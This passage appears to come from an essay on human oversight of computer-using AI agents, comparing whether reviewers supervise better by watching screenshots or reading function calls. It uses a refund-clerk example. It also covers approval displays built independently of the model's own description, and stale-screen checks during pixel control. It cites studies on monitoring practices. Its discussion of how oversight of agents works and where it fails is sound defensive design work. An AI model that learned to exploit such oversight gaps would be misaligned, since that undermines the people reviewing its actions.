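None of these experiments compared agents' interfaces to the computer. Chen and colleagues varied the oversight strategy, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how they displayed the agent's work, and Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code was correct and whether its faults were visible. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies people overseeing agents on manipulative websites, not the effect of the agent's interface.

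No published study appears to have changed the agent's interface while keeping the reviewer's task the same, so claims that one interface is easier to supervise rest on indirect evidence. Such a study could take one set of refunds, put the same mistakes into each version, and show some reviewers the function calls and others the screenshots. The original tasks from *GUI vs. CLI* would be a good starting point because agents have already done them both ways. Zhu and Cai recommend measuring how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they use, and whether they repair the damage.

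### Watching the screen or reading the calls

One argument for showing reviewers screens is that they are familiar. A clerk who has used the refund page for years can recognize a wrong name or an unexpected warning without learning anything new. In the first Magentic-UI study, more participants preferred visual evidence than preferred text. The cart example also supports using screens, because the browser showed two items when the text log incorrectly listed three.

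A clerk can also stop a screen-based agent before it finishes. The agent opens the form, types the amount and confirms it in separate steps, so the clerk can see the form for order 1043 before any money moves. Batching can remove this chance by running all the steps at once. The clerk also has to be watching, and people watch less than designers might hope. In the same study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, largely because it was slow.

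Watching also takes a long time. If an agent needs three rounds for each refund and 11 seconds per round, as in one set of *cua-speedrun* trials, 400 refunds take about three hours and 40 minutes. A script could issue the same refunds in seconds, too fast for the clerk to intervene, but the clerk could afterward sort a list of the calls by amount or search it for repeated order numbers. Screens are therefore better for watching a few important actions, and function calls are better for reviewing many routine ones.

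The main objection to function calls is that they require technical knowledge. A clerk may not know what `execute_sql` does, or whether `amount: 30` means dollars or cents. A call also doesn't display its side effects, such as an email to the customer. But the clerk doesn't have to read the raw call. A program can combine its arguments with the shop's own records and display a request like this:

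```
Refund $30.00 to Maria Lopez
Order 1042: paid $80.00, already refunded $30.00
The customer will receive an email.
```

The second line would reveal the repeated refund. The program should build this approval request without using the model's description, since the model may have misunderstood what it is doing. Someone has to write such a display for each important function, and it can't cover a script the agent has just written.

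Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee careful review either. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, the same shortcut that failed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning the work with it. They monitored it as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also distinguish between auditing an agent afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it. An interface can be good for one of these practices and poor for another.

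Under pixel control, the screen can also change while the agent waits for approval. If the clerk takes ten minutes to respond, the button may have moved since the agent took the screenshot it used to propose the click. The harness should take a new screenshot, check that the order and amount still match what the clerk approved, and ask again if they don't. A function call still identifies order 1042 after ten minutes, but another clerk may have refunded the order in the meantime, so the shop's server should check for an earlier refund before it pays.
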